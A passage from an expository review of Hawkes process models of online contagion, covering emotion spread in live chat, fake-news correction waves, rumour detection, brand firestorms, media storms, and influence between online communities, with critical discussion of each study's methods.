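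One of the networks they tested, DeepHawkes, borrows its structure from the Hawkes model. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) describes a version that follows every path from the original post to a later share, summarises each path with a neural network, and weights it by how recent it is instead of using a kernel. In a small test by Peng and colleagues on 1,000 artificial cascades split by date, DeepHawkes had a lower error than a basic neural network, while CasFlow had a higher one. The Hawkes structure may therefore help a network to forecast, but the fitted network has no single number corresponding to n, so a company cannot use it to estimate how much of a backlash is contagion.

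*Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (2025) argues that earlier Hawkes models of retweets and discussions, including SEISMIC, deal with a relatively rare kind of cascade and offer no principled way to study cascades in general. Its own model allows for a few posts that draw very many replies and for activity that varies with the time of day. This is still a Hawkes model, so it refines self-excitation and does not show whether a model without self-excitation would do as well.

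Models with different mechanisms can also make the same forecast. When an account with millions of followers tweets, nearly all retweets come directly from those followers, so SEISMIC's intensity is close to a declining Poisson rate, much like the one in Lee and Wilkinson's model. The two models differ when a second large account joins in. About 30 minutes after the tweet about Gaddafi and Bieber appeared, the car maker Chevrolet retweeted it. In SEISMIC, the rate should jump in proportion to Chevrolet's number of followers, while in the Poisson model it should keep falling. Zhao and colleagues think that Chevrolet's retweet may have kept the tweet popular. One case cannot show whether it did, since large accounts tend to share posts that are already spreading. Comparing many tweets that a large account retweeted with similar tweets that none did would test the mechanism more directly than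 another forecast of final size.

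## Whether anger and criticism spread differently

The basic model treats an angry post and a friendly one alike. But criticism could have a higher branching ratio, n, which would make a backlash both larger and longer, or a kernel that fades more slowly, which would make it longer but not larger. To test for either, researchers need events labeled for emotion, hostility or truth, and few studies have combined such labels with a Hawkes model.

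### Six emotions in live chat

The most direct test uses chat from live YouTube videos. In *Quantification of Interdependent Emotion Dynamics in Online Interactions*, Luo, Sornette and Lera (2024) collected 92,412 chat messages from 397 videos (780 hours) on 27 topics. They trained a language model on labelled tweets and used it to label each message and each subtitle line for joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. A message can have several labels.

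They then fitted a multivariate Hawkes process with one stream for each of six emotions. The expected rate of angry messages at a given moment is the sum of three parts. The first is a constant, for messages that neither the video nor the chat prompted. The second comes from the video, where each emotional subtitle raises the rate, with a peak after two seconds and half of the effect within ten. The third comes from the chat, where each earlier emotional message raises the rate by an amount that depends on its emotion and fades exponentially. The rates for the other five emotions have the same three parts, and the whole model has 84 parameters.

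In an average video, earlier chat messages accounted for about 80% of the intensity of joy and about half of the intensity of surprise. Luo and colleagues describe the joy result as peers having four times the influence of the video. However, the other 20% for joy covers everything outside the chat, and typically only about a fifth of the outside part came from the video, while the rest came from the model's constant term.

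Joy was the most self-exciting emotion. One joyful message directly triggered an average of 0.77 more joyful messages, compared with about 0.25 for anger and for disgust and 0.21 for sadness. Surprise and fear hardly spread. With several streams, n becomes a table with one branching ratio for each pair of emotions. The table's largest eigenvalue, called its spectral radius, determines whether cascades die out. Luo and colleagues estimated it at 0.80, which gives an average cascade of five messages. If each emotion triggered only itself, the average cascade would be 4.3 messages for joy and 1.3 for anger, including the first message.

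By these estimates, anger is less contagious than joy, though many people would expect the opposite in an online backlash. But the labels are broad: joy also includes anticipation, optimism, love and trust, so it covers most friendly talk.

### Why joy may look more contagious than it is

Joyful messages were also about ten times as common as angry ones, with a median of 1.63 a minute against 0.16. By the mean and variance formula, hidden changes in the outside rate inflate n more when events are frequent. Such changes can affect the results here because the model uses the same constant for all 397 videos, although some chats are livelier than others. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping the quietest and busiest fifths of the videos, but the remaining ones still differ.

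If half of the videos draw one joyful message a minute and the other half draw three, and nobody influences anybody, the true value of n is 0. In windows of 20 minutes, however, the formula gives n ≈ 0.70 for joy. If angry messages follow the same pattern at a tenth of the rate, it gives 0.29. These values are close to the published 0.77 and 0.25, so a difference in frequency alone could produce a gap of this size. The example doesn't show that Luo and colleagues' estimates are wrong, because they used maximum likelihood instead of this formula. An analyst could test whether frequency explains the gap by giving each video its own constant background rate.

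Subtitles also miss much of what viewers react to. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they omit tone of voice and images. If a goalkeeper drops the ball and hundreds of people type at once, the commentator's words may carry no emotional label, and the fitted model then treats the burst as contagion within the chat. As in the basic model, one viewer who types three angry lines in a row also counts as contagion.

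Emotion itself may have little effect on how messages spread. Luo and colleagues fitted a single-stream model to 66,235 messages with no emotional label and found a branching ratio of 0.86, higher than the ratio for joy. These messages thus appear at least as contagious as those expressing any emotion, perhaps because people in a chat room answer one another whatever the mood.

### How long anger lasts

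Luo and colleagues also report that negative emotions last nearly twice as long as positive ones. This refers to the length of the direct memory, which in their model depends on the emotion of the responding message, so angry messages respond to older messages than joyful ones do.

Total activity lasts longer than the direct memory by a factor of 1/(1 − n), which is 4.3 for joy but only 1.3 for anger, because anger has a lower n. Anger's direct memory is twice as long as joy's, so its total activity lasts about 2.7 times as long as joy's direct memory. By these estimates, a burst of joy in the chat would outlast a burst of anger.

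Anger and disgust also trigger each other, which narrows the gap with joy. If each triggers the other as often as it triggers itself, their joint branching ratio is about 0.5, and an angry burst lasts 4 times as long as joy's direct memory, still slightly less than a joyful burst. The cross-triggering is uncertain because the language model often gave both labels to the same message. When one message with both labels follows another, nobody can tell whether the earlier anger or the earlier disgust prompted it. Luo and colleagues note that this may explain part of the measured cross-triggering. Anger and disgust may be better understood as one feeling, outrage, with two labels.

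Disgust and sadness also triggered joy, but joy did not trigger disgust or sadness. Luo and colleagues suggest trolling, in which people enjoy provoking others, as an explanation. But their joy label includes love, optimism and trust, so messages consoling sad viewers would produce the same pattern.

The study's political videos come closest to a public controversy. In them, peer influence dominated even more strongly, anger and disgust again triggered each other, and joy was still the most contagious emotion. But this subsample has only 3,043 messages, too few to estimate 84 parameters well.

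These results are weak evidence about a controversy that lasts for weeks. The median video ran for 107 minutes, and Luo and colleagues limited the fading time to at most 20 minutes. Even with that maximum for every emotion and a spectral radius of 0.80, activity would fall to 37% of its starting level in 100 minutes. The data don't include a post that an angry viewer writes the next morning. Everyone in the chat also sees the same messages at the same moment, which suits a model with one common intensity. In a public dispute, people see the criticism at different times and on different sites, and many see it in the news.

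### A second wave when people change their minds

A product's reception can turn negative even if anger is no more contagious than enthusiasm. For example, a demonstration video may first spread because people admire it, then spread again because they learn that the company staged it. Both waves concern the same video, but the second has its own starting time, strength and rate of decline.

Murayama, Wakamiya and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the spread of fake news on Twitter*, built a model of this kind for false stories. In the first stage, people share a story as ordinary news. At a correction time, t꜀, they start to recognise that it is false, and the falsehood spreads as a news story in its own right. The intensity is

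λ(t) = p₁(t) · h₁(t) + p₂(t) · h₂(t).

Here h₁ adds up the followers of everyone who posted before t꜀, and h₂ adds up the followers of everyone who posted after it. Both weight followers by how likely they are to be reacting now, using SEISMIC's reaction times. The infection rates p₁ and p₂ each have their own strength and decline exponentially at their own speed, but they share a daily rhythm. If the second wave exactly continues the first, the model reduces to a single cascade, and no correction time can be identified from the data.

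Murayama and colleagues tested the model on six American stories from 2019 and 19 Japanese ones that circulated after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Some of the Japanese stories were rumours about the nuclear accident, such as claims that seaweed and the antiseptic Isodin protect people from radiation. For each story, they fitted the model to the first half of the record and made hourly forecasts of the second half.

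The two-stage model's mean error was 32% lower than a single-cascade model's for the American stories and 42% lower for the Japanese ones. It also fitted better by the Akaike criterion for all six American stories and 17 of the 19 Japanese ones. The median error fell less, by 28% and 10% respectively, so much of the gain came from hours with large errors. The second cascade was weaker than the first in about two-thirds of the American stories and four-fifths of the Japanese ones.

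The typical correction time was 32 hours after the original post for the American stories and 37 hours for the Japanese ones. Murayama and colleagues compare this with earlier work in which fact-checking sites caught false stories after 10 to 20 hours, and infer that users realized the stories were false 10 to 20 hours after the sites did. The estimates may partly reflect the method. The fitting procedure only allows a correction time (t꜀) between 10% and 90% of the way through the observed period. In the forecasting test, a typical Japanese story was observed for about 78 hours, so the middle of that range is 39 hours, close to the 37-hour estimate.

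The wording of the posts gives some independent support for the estimated correction times, since the model was fitted only to when posts appeared. In several Japanese stories, terms such as "false rumor" became common around the estimated time. For a made-up story about a large Turkish donation to Japan, "false rumor" was among the most frequent words only after that time.

The forecasts are weaker evidence of why the spreading changed. In the examples that Murayama and colleagues plot, the single-cascade model predicted too many later posts, and the two-stage model did better because it allowed for a slowdown. Any event that changed the rate of sharing partway through, such as a newspaper report or a bigger story elsewhere, could have the same effect. The two-stage model also assigns every post after t꜀ to the second cascade, even if the person posting still believes the story.

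The two-stage model is still a good candidate for a backlash that begins as approval. Filimonov and Sornette used joined series to show that fitting a single Hawkes model across a change of regime can overestimate contagion, and a model with a turning point could avoid that error. For a product launch, an analyst would fit the two stages to the times of all posts about the product, then check whether critical posts become common at the estimated t꜀. If they were common from the first hour, there was no change of opinion to model. For the few stories that a single cascade fitted better, Murayama and colleagues similarly suggest that people may have known from the start that the stories were false, or not have cared.

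### Telling rumours apart by how they spread

If hostile or false messages spread differently, their spreading pattern should help to identify them. Naumzik and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media*, tested this on 13,650 Twitter cascades that fact-checking organisations had rated. They fitted one Hawkes model to false rumours and another to true ones. For a new cascade, they compute how probable it is under each model, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the rumour is false.

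The training set had 750 true and 750 false rumour cascades, and the test set had the other 12,150. The method caught 61% of the false rumours and wrongly flagged 31% of the true ones. Given one true and one false rumour, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 69% of the time (the AUC, which is 50% for guessing). The best competitor, a neural network, scored 66%. By these figures, about 11% of the test cascades were false, so only one in five of the cascades that the method flagged was false.

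The spreading pattern accounts for only part of the model's performance. The strength of each retweet in the model depends on the user's follower count and other facts about the user, on the emotional words in the original tweet, and on whether that tweet is political. A version with only the facts about users scored 58%. In the full model, response time and elapsed time had almost the same effects for true and false rumours. The larger differences were in content, the users involved, and how far a retweet was from the original.

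The scores at different times also suggest that most of the usable information was there at the start, in the tweet and its early sharers. The method scored 70% within 30 minutes and 71% after five retweets, and no better with the complete cascade. If the growth of the cascade were the main evidence, more of it should have helped.

Other things being equal, tweets with more negative words drew fewer retweets and tweets with more positive words drew more, among both true and false rumours. The live-chat study also found no extra contagion from negative emotion. The two studies could share a bias, though, since both rely on automated labels and neither controls for what people would have posted without seeing the earlier messages.

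### Warnings from the first ten comments

Two studies test whether hostile outbursts can be forecast from early comments, but neither fits a Hawkes model. *Forecasting "Neg Storms"*, by Akter, Singh and Atrey, uses 1,969 Instagram threads and 199 Reddit threads with at least ten comments each. A language model labelled every comment as toxic or not. The severity score subtracts the rate of toxic comments during the first ten comments from the rate in a later stretch of the thread, and gives short, sharp bursts more weight. The stretch with the highest value sets the score. In one Instagram thread, eight toxic comments arrived within 60 seconds.

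They then tried to predict from the first ten comments whether a thread would score above the median:

| Information from the first ten comments | AUC | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 70% | 63% |
| Timing only | 76% | 71% |
| Both | 79.7% | 71% |

Timing predicted severity better than the words did, and using both did not increase the share of correct predictions over timing alone. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 217 threads, so each AUC has a sampling error of around three points, and the gap between 70% and 76% is only suggestive.

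The design of the comparison also favours timing. The severity score is a rate per unit of time, so a thread with rapid comments can score high even if only a modest share of them are toxic. Some of the timing measures, such as the gaps between toxic comments and the growth in their number, also use the toxicity labels, so they depend on what people said as well as when they said it.

By contrast, Shala and colleagues' firestorm detector uses the text of comments but not their timing. After every five comments, a language model (GPT-4o mini) assesses the thread so far. The detector issues a warning when the share of negative comments reaches 40%, escalation reaches 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least three people are involved, and the model classifies the thread as an emerging or ongoing firestorm.

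In 120 test threads, the detector caught 59 of the 60 firestorms after an average of 8.6 comments from four people. It also raised an alarm in 13 of the 60 calm threads, or 22%. Half of the test threads were firestorms, a much higher share than normal. If one thread in a hundred were a firestorm, a company that monitored 10,000 threads would catch 98 of the 100 firestorms and receive about 2,150 false alarms. Real performance could be worse, because 40 of the 100 firestorms in the full collection came from political forums but only three of the 100 calm threads did, so a detector could do well partly by recognising political argument. One person also assigned all the labels.

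Such a detector treats ten angry comments in a minute the same as ten over a week. The Instagram and Reddit results suggest that this discards useful information. A self-exciting process would produce fast early comments, but a celebrity with millions of followers also gets ten comments in a minute without any of them influencing the others. A Hawkes model could help separate the two cases by comparing a thread's pace with the pace expected for the size of its audience. Ten comments are too few to estimate n for a single thread, so an analyst would have to estimate it from many earlier threads and apply it to the new one. Adding the resulting intensity to the language model's estimates, and testing both on threads from a later period, would show whether self-excitation improves the warnings.

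### Which brand firestorms last

Marketing studies cover longer periods than the chat and comment data. Hansen, Kupfer and Hennig-Thurau (2018), in *Brand crises in the digital age*, searched German tweets from 2012 to 2014 for the word "shitstorm", the usual German term for a firestorm, together with any of 700 brand names. They found 78 cases with at least ten tweets about the same complaint on one day, and counted a case as over when no new tweet had appeared for more than three days. A typical case, measured by the geometric mean, had about 370 tweets over ten days. Under the live chat estimates, a case could not last nearly that long without new input from outside.

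Hansen and colleagues had daily survey scores of brand perception for 60 of the cases. They extended the trend from the year before the firestorm as a forecast and compared it with the actual scores. In the first week, 58% of the brands scored below the forecast, by an average of 3.4%. Two years later, 40% scored below it, by an average of 6.9%.

These figures are weaker evidence of harm than they seem. Even if firestorms had no effect, about half of the brands would fall below their forecast by chance. The observed 35 of 60 is not clearly more than that, and the 24 of 60 two years later is fewer. One year's trend is also a poor guide to the following two years. A comparison with similar brands that had no firestorm would have been more convincing.

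Firestorms with more tweets were associated with worse scores in the first week and after two years. Complaints about a faulty product or service did more damage than complaints about offensive advertising or other communication. A picture or video in the first tweet was associated with a larger drop in the first week but not later. The length of the firestorm and the number of news articles had no clear effect on the scores. If volume matters and duration doesn't, a company should worry more about n than about how slowly each post's influence fades, because n multiplies the number of posts.

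Most people did not remember the firestorms. Around the end of 2015, between one and four years after the events, Hansen and colleagues showed 997 people, with an average age of 25, the logo of one of the brands and asked whether they remembered a firestorm. About 24% said they did, and 10% also picked the right reason from a list. People were more likely to know the reason if the firestorm had more tweets, lasted longer, began with a picture or video, or concerned a social issue such as working conditions. However, duration had no clear effect on what people thought of the brand.

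Studies that start from known firestorms leave out the complaints that never grew into one. In *Beyond the Spike*, Pauwels, Hewett and colleagues (2025) instead started from days with unusually heavy news coverage of American fast-food and clothing chains between 2010 and 2015, which gave them 510 incidents. They followed each incident from three days before to three days after, and grouped the curves with dynamic time warping, which matches curves of similar shape even if one is shifted or stretched in time. The table gives the number of incidents in each group for tweet volume and for a daily survey of how many people had recently heard about the company.

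| Shape over the seven days | Tweets | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Peak around the incident, then back to normal | 282 | 238 |
| Still rising on the last day | 155 | 101 |
| High beforehand, lowest on or after the day of the incident | 21 | 75 |
| Other ups and downs | 14 | 70 |

On Twitter, about 60% of the incidents in the table faded within three days, and a third were still growing. The kind of incident hardly predicted whether it faded or grew. Legal and financial matters made up 42% of the incidents that faded and 39% of those that grew, and marketing problems made up 21% and 22%. Three days of follow-up is too short to show whether the growing incidents lasted for weeks or peaked the next morning. Not all of the incidents were scandals, since news coverage was unusually positive on the day of about half of them.

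Pauwels and colleagues also measured how far share returns departed from what investors would normally expect. The average difference was −3.5% where news coverage turned briefly negative and −9.3% with five or more press releases. They advise retailers to issue fewer releases, but companies probably issue more when an incident is worse, so the releases may not have caused the lower returns. Their predictions for incidents they had set aside for testing were also typically off by 7.6 percentage points, more than most of the differences they report.

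## News coverage and influence between communities

A backlash rarely stays on one website, as reporters write about angry posts, readers share the articles, and rival newspapers follow up. A Hawkes model of a single stream must treat all outside influence as background, even when it comes from a news report that responded to earlier posts. A model with several streams can represent influence in both directions. Media researchers described this feedback between posts and news coverage long before anyone fitted such a model.

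### Media hypes and media storms

Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Johanna Habermeier described news waves in 1995, in which a key event leads journalists to report more on similar events. Peter Vasterman's 2005 term media hype covers only waves in which coverage produces more coverage of the same issue. In 2014 Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave proposed the term media storm for an explosive and lasting increase in coverage, whatever its cause. In a Hawkes model, a media hype must have a high branching ratio, n, while a media storm could come entirely from outside events.

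Researchers usually explain media storms by two mechanisms. After an outlet covers a subject heavily, its editors consider further stories on it more newsworthy and lower their threshold for publishing them. Outlets also copy one another, known as intermedia agenda setting, because they take a rival's coverage as a sign that a story matters. The first mechanism would raise an outlet's intensity after its own articles, and the second after other outlets' articles. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023), in *When it Rains, it Pours*, looked for signs of both in 4.2 million online articles that 815 outlets, mostly American, published between April 2020 and December 2021.

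They trained a language model to recognise when two articles were about the same story and used it to group the articles by story. A story counted as a storm if its coverage lasted at least a week and at least five outlets each gave it 3% or more of their articles over some three-day period. The 98 storms that met this definition averaged 208 articles, 76 outlets and 15 days. The average duration partly reflects the definition, which excluded stories covered for less than a week.

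Coverage typically rose for about three days, fell steadily until day 10 and declined more slowly afterwards. Either an outside shock followed by cascades or an event that keeps producing news would create this shape. Thirteen storms peaked on or after day 15, eight of them about foreseeable events such as elections, court cases and votes in Congress. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd, peaked 48 days after the story began, when the jury returned its verdict. A Hawkes model with a constant background rate could fit that peak only as a late burst of contagion.

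To test the threshold mechanism, Litterer and colleagues measured the share of coverage that the outlets in each storm gave to its general topic, excluding the storm's own articles. This share rose by 1.1 percentage points from its average over the two weeks before the storm to its highest level afterwards. The measure would almost certainly show some rise even if nothing had changed, because the highest of 15 days normally exceeds the average of 14 others, although averaging over 98 storms makes this effect smaller. The share also started to rise before the storms began. Litterer and colleagues suggest that outlets prepare for events they expect, in which case they would be responding to those events and not to earlier articles.

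To measure agenda setting, Litterer and colleagues took the first article that each outlet published on a storm and gave credit to every outlet that had covered it in the previous two days. No outlet led consistently, but the public broadcasters PBS and NPR and the website Yahoo News led more often than most, and reliable national outlets tended to precede local and less reliable ones. Under this rule, if all newsrooms learn of an event from the same police statement, the fastest gets credit for influencing the rest. The researchers call their results "merely correlational".

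### The Las Vegas news cascade

In *Stochastics of News Article Propagation*, a small student project for a university course, Wang, Madugula and Thavamani (2026) fitted Hawkes models to news coverage of the October 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. The shooting was not a controversy about a technology, but the project is a good worked example because they fitted models with and without contagion to the same data and broke down the results.

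Their data are daily counts of 2,702 articles over 91 days, 489 of them on the first day. The fullest model gives the expected number of articles on day t as

λ(t) = A · e^(−β₀t) + c + n · N(t − 1).

N(t − 1) is the number of articles on the previous day, and the first term is an outside shock that starts at A and fades at the rate β₀. The first day has no previous count, so the expected number of articles is A + c. Setting n = 0 gives a decaying rate without contagion, and removing the shock gives a pure Hawkes model with a constant background c. The table gives the log-likelihood of each version, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

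| Model | Parameters | All 91 days | First day only | Other 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying rate, no contagion | 3 | −513 | −6 | −508 |
| Pure Hawkes | 2 | −2,004 | −1,360 | −644 |
| Both combined | 4 | −389 | −4 | −385 |

The pure Hawkes model fits badly mainly because of the first day. No articles precede that day, so the model predicts only its background rate of 11.5 articles, while the data contain 489. The first day accounts for about 91% of the 1,491 points by which the pure Hawkes model trails the decaying rate. The first day's rate is almost unconstrained in the other two models, which put it at 451 and 489 articles. Most of the gap therefore shows only that the shooting was an outside event, which was already known.

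On the other 90 days, which are more informative, the pure Hawkes model still trails the decaying rate by 136 points, though it might have done better if Wang and colleagues had fitted it to those days alone. The combined model beats the decaying rate by 123 points, so yesterday's count helps predict today's even after allowing for a fading shock.

Modelling the shock also raises the estimate of contagion, from n = 0.61 in the pure Hawkes model to 0.72 in the combined one. In the pure model, a higher background rate makes the first day slightly less improbable, so the fit raises the rate to 11.5 articles a day. That is about 1,050 articles over 91 days, which leaves about 1,650 attributed to contagion. In the combined model, the decaying term absorbs the shock, and the constant c falls to about 2 articles a day. Together the two terms supply about 750 articles, which leaves about 1,950 attributed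 to contagion. The average cascade grows from 2.6 articles to 3.6.

This bias is the opposite of the one Filimonov and Sornette found, because their busy days followed other busy days. In the Las Vegas data, the jump comes on the first day, when no earlier articles could have triggered it, so the fit has to attribute it to the background rate. Whether a shock raises or lowers n can therefore depend on when the record starts.

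### Why daily counts leave a one-day lag

Wang and colleagues also fixed the kernel's fading rate β in the pure Hawkes model at values from 0.05 to 32 a day, fitting μ and n each time. The log-likelihood rose steadily from −3,671 to −2,004 and stopped changing once β reached 10. At that rate, an article from two days ago has about 0.005% of the influence of one from yesterday, so the kernel is effectively a one-day lag, which their combined model uses from the start.

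The likely reason is that daily totals hide same-day responses, as with the Reddit comments. Only the spillover into the next day remains, and a kernel that fades as fast as possible describes it best. The n of 0.72 is then the number of articles today that go with each article yesterday, which may differ greatly from the number that one article directly sets off. It implies that coverage above the usual level halves every 2.2 days once the shock has faded. (The paper's discussion mentions half-lives of 1.75 days for the shock and 8.2 days for the kernel, which do not match its own fitted values. Those give 0.31 days for the shock.)

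Some of the 0.72 is probably not contagion. Newspapers publish less at weekends, so a weekday with many articles usually follows another, and in the model this can only count as influence. A police announcement that outlets cover for two days would inflate the estimate in the same way. Wang and colleagues report that the model's errors still follow a strong weekly pattern, and that allowing for the day of the week would improve the Akaike criterion by about 148 points, compared with 247 from adding contagion to the decaying rate. A fairer comparison would be with a rate without contagion that has a weekly rhythm and declines fast at first and slowly later, but Wang and colleagues did not fit one. They also did not test the models on held-out days.

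Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis for Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in August 2017. This time the pure Hawkes model fit much better than the decaying rate, with a log-likelihood of −905 against −4,539, and n was about 0.95. But coverage of Harvey built up over several days, and a rate that can only fall cannot fit a build-up, so the model without contagion was bound to fit poorly. The search terms were also broad, such as "harvey relief", and brought in business articles that mention the storm in passing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the search terms may partly explain the difference between the two events.

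### Several streams at once

Newspapers and their critics, or Reddit and Twitter, need a stream each. In a multivariate Hawkes process, the intensity of stream k is

λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σⱼ Σ nₖⱼ · gₖⱼ(t − tᵢ),

where the inner sum runs over the past events of stream j and the outer one over all streams, including k itself. As in the live-chat study, each pair of streams has its own branching ratio, here nₖⱼ for the effect of stream j on stream k. Two streams have four such ratios, which form a matrix of influences.

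Wang and colleagues give an example with two streams. They divided the Las Vegas articles into those from reliable and unreliable outlets, using scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. With the one-day lag, the fitted matrix is:

| Articles triggered the next day | By one unreliable article | By one reliable article |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Reliable | 0.32 | 0.37 |

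Each unreliable article is associated with 0.32 more reliable articles the next day, while each reliable article is associated with only 0.16 more unreliable ones. If these associations were causal, an unreliable article would eventually lead to a total of 3.1 reliable and unreliable articles, including itself, and a reliable article would lead to 2.4. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 0.63, below 1, so every cascade eventually ends.

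Wang and colleagues suggest that the 0.32 may reflect fact-checks and rebuttals. Another possibility is that unreliable outlets publish rumours at once while reliable ones wait for confirmation of the same facts, which would produce the same order without any influence. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the estimates are rough. When Wang and colleagues simulated 500 days of data with known parameters, their estimates were off by up to 20%, and the real record covers only 91 days. A simpler model, which predicts each day's mix of reliable and unreliable articles from the previous day's mix, fitted about as well with four parameters instead of six, so the matrix is not needed if the only goal is to forecast the mix.

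The streams can also describe what articles say. Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *How News Evolves?*, collected 44,403 articles about two events, the actor Jussie Smollett's report of an assault in 2019 and the crash of a Ukrainian airliner in Iran in 2020. They used software to reduce sentences to statements of the form "subject, verb, object". The three streams are daily counts of changes to statements from the first days of coverage: new facts attached to a statement, new links between statements, and rewordings of the same relationship. Because many changes fall on the same day, Zhang and Zhang used a version of the model for daily counts.

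The background rate of rewordings was higher for entertainment outlets than for major news organisations, at 0.79 against 0.57 for the Smollett story and 0.61 against 0.46 for the crash. The same approach could show whether coverage of a technology accident adds facts or mostly rephrases old ones. But Zhang and Zhang set the kernel's decay rate in advance, at 0.5 a day, and the split between background and influence depends on that choice.

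### Measuring influence between online communities

The standard way to measure influence between websites comes from *The Web Centipede* (2017), a study of news links on Twitter, Reddit and the Politically Incorrect board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Each link has its own Hawkes model with eight streams: Twitter, the 4chan board and six Reddit forums. An event is one post of the link. The weight from Twitter to a forum is the expected number of posts in that forum caused by one tweet of the link.

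This method assumes that each stream's background rate covers the rest of the Web, including Facebook, so that the weights measure only the influence of the communities in the model. The assumption holds if Facebook's influence is steady, because the background rate is constant. But a link that suddenly becomes popular on Facebook will reach several of the eight communities at about the same time, and the model can attribute that burst only to influence among the eight.

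The study fitted models only to links that had appeared on Twitter, on the 4chan board and in at least one of the six forums. Most links did not spread that widely, since 82% of links to alternative news sites and 89% of links to mainstream ones appeared on only one of the three platforms. The weights therefore describe links that spread to all three platforms, and would overstate the influence of a typical post.

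*On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) refined the method to follow influence through several steps. Suppose that when a post appears, 20% of the intensity in its community comes from the background, 50% from an earlier 4chan post and 30% from an earlier tweet. The method attributes the post to those sources in the same proportions, then passes on the tweet's 30% to whatever caused the tweet. Adding up these shares over all posts gives each community's total influence, including influence that passed through a third site.

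They applied this to image memes from July 2016 to July 2017 and reported influence in two ways. Raw influence is the percentage of posts in one community that another caused. Normalized influence is the number of posts caused divided by the number of posts in the source community. If 1,000 posts in one forum cause 100 tweets and 10 posts in another cause 5, the first forum has more raw influence, but the second has five times as much normalized influence. The 4chan board had the largest raw influence of any outside community on the two other fringe communities and on Reddit, mainly because it posted so many memes. The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump, had the most influence per meme. The study drew its memes from the three fringe communities, so memes that circulated only on the larger sites are missing.

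### Conspiracy claims, including 5G

Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues (2021), in *Soros, Child Sacrifices, and 5G*, used the same approach for 189 conspiracy claims that the fact-checking site Snopes examined between 2016 and 2021. They trained a program to choose the best search words for each claim, and found about 66,000 Reddit posts, 289,000 Reddit comments and 380,000 tweets from a 1% sample of all tweets. They fitted a multivariate Hawkes model to each claim, with one stream per community, then combined the results into a measure of normalized influence.

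The forums devoted to conspiracy theories had little influence on other communities. The conservative forum r/Conservative had the most, followed by r/worldnews, r/news and r/AskReddit, which are forums for general news and questions. The ranking changed with the subject:

| Subject | Claims | Most influential community |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 189 | r/Conservative |
| Hillary Clinton | 42 | r/news |
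| Donald Trump | 22 | r/Conservative |
| Covid-19 | 44 | r/worldnews |

Paudel and colleagues conclude that mainstream news communities play a major role in spreading conspiracy theories, and that banning conspiracy forums would do little to reduce discussion elsewhere. But they count any post that mentions a claim as an event, whether it supports, reports or mocks the claim, so the study measures influence on how much people talk about a claim, not on how many believe it. When they read posts about the claim that a "Jewish" laser had started California's wildfires, they found that the news forums mostly reported the story and that people on Twitter were mostly critical.

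Some estimates are also so large that a causal reading is doubtful. For claims about Trump, the estimated influence of r/Conservative on Twitter was 210%, or about two sampled tweets for every post or comment in the forum. Since the sample contains 1% of tweets, that implies about 200 tweets for each post or comment. It seems far more likely that both communities were responding to the same news.

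In a made-up example, every television report prompts 10 posts in a news forum within minutes and 50 tweets over the next hour, and nobody reads both sites. Because the tweets follow the posts, a Hawkes model that omits the reports would estimate that each forum post triggers about five tweets, an influence of 500%, although deleting every forum post would leave the number of tweets unchanged. The estimate would reflect the forum's speed and Twitter's size. News forums respond quickly to news, so their high ranking in the conspiracy study could have the same origin.

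Paudel and colleagues mention 5G in their title but report no separate estimate for claims about it. Their closest result is for the 44 claims about Covid-19, since a common rumour in 2020 blamed 5G masts for the disease. In that group, r/worldnews had an influence of 166% on Twitter and r/politics had an influence of 77%. Because these figures are pooled, they don't show whether claims about 5G followed the same route as the other Covid-19 claims.

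A model for 5G alone would also need enough data. Eight communities have 64 influences between them to estimate, and half of the 189 claims had 124 sampled tweets or fewer. The claims' long lifespans are another problem for a model with a constant background. More than 80% of the claims kept coming up for over a year on both Reddit and Twitter, and the news that revives a claim will change many times over several years.

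### Whether Twitter activity preceded protest news

Influence between social media and the press is closer to what a company faces in a backlash. In *Hawkes Processes on Social and Mass Media*, Lindström, Lindgren and Sainudiin asked whether tweets supporting Black Lives Matter preceded news reports of street protests after the killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020. They had 23 million tweets from about five weeks but fitted their model to a single day, 28 May, when the protests were starting to spread across the United States.

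One stream contained 10,774 original tweets from users who supported the Black Lives Matter movement. Opponents also used the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter, so Lindström and colleagues identified supporters by grouping accounts according to who retweeted whom. The other stream contained 3,341 news items that mentioned both a protest and George Floyd, taken from GDELT, a database that monitors news media worldwide. GDELT adds items in batches every 15 minutes, so the researchers gave each item a random time within its 15-minute interval.

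They tested for Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. In a Hawkes model this has a simple form: stream j Granger-causes stream k exactly when the kernel from j to k is not zero. Lindström and colleagues estimated the influences and then resampled the data 1,000 times to obtain 99% intervals:

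| Influence | Estimate | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One tweet on news items | 0.022 | 0.015 to 0.029 |
| One news item on tweets | 0.033 | 0 to 0.094 |

The interval for the influence of tweets on news excludes zero, but the interval for the influence of news on tweets does not. Lindström and colleagues conclude that Twitter activity Granger-caused the news reports and that they cannot show the reverse. However, the estimated influence of news on tweets is larger, though less precise, so the test does not show that influence ran mainly from Twitter to the press. Taken at face value, the estimate of 0.022 news items per tweet implies that the 10,774 tweets directly triggered only about 230 of the 3,341 news items, or 7%.

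Nearly all the rest comes from each stream's influence on itself. The estimated branching ratio is 0.99 within Twitter and 0.92 within the news, which puts the whole system almost exactly at the critical point. Filimonov and Sornette showed that fits assuming a constant background rate often give such values when the rate actually changes. Outside conditions changed a great deal that day, as the protests grew and turned violent and people in different time zones woke up and went to bed.

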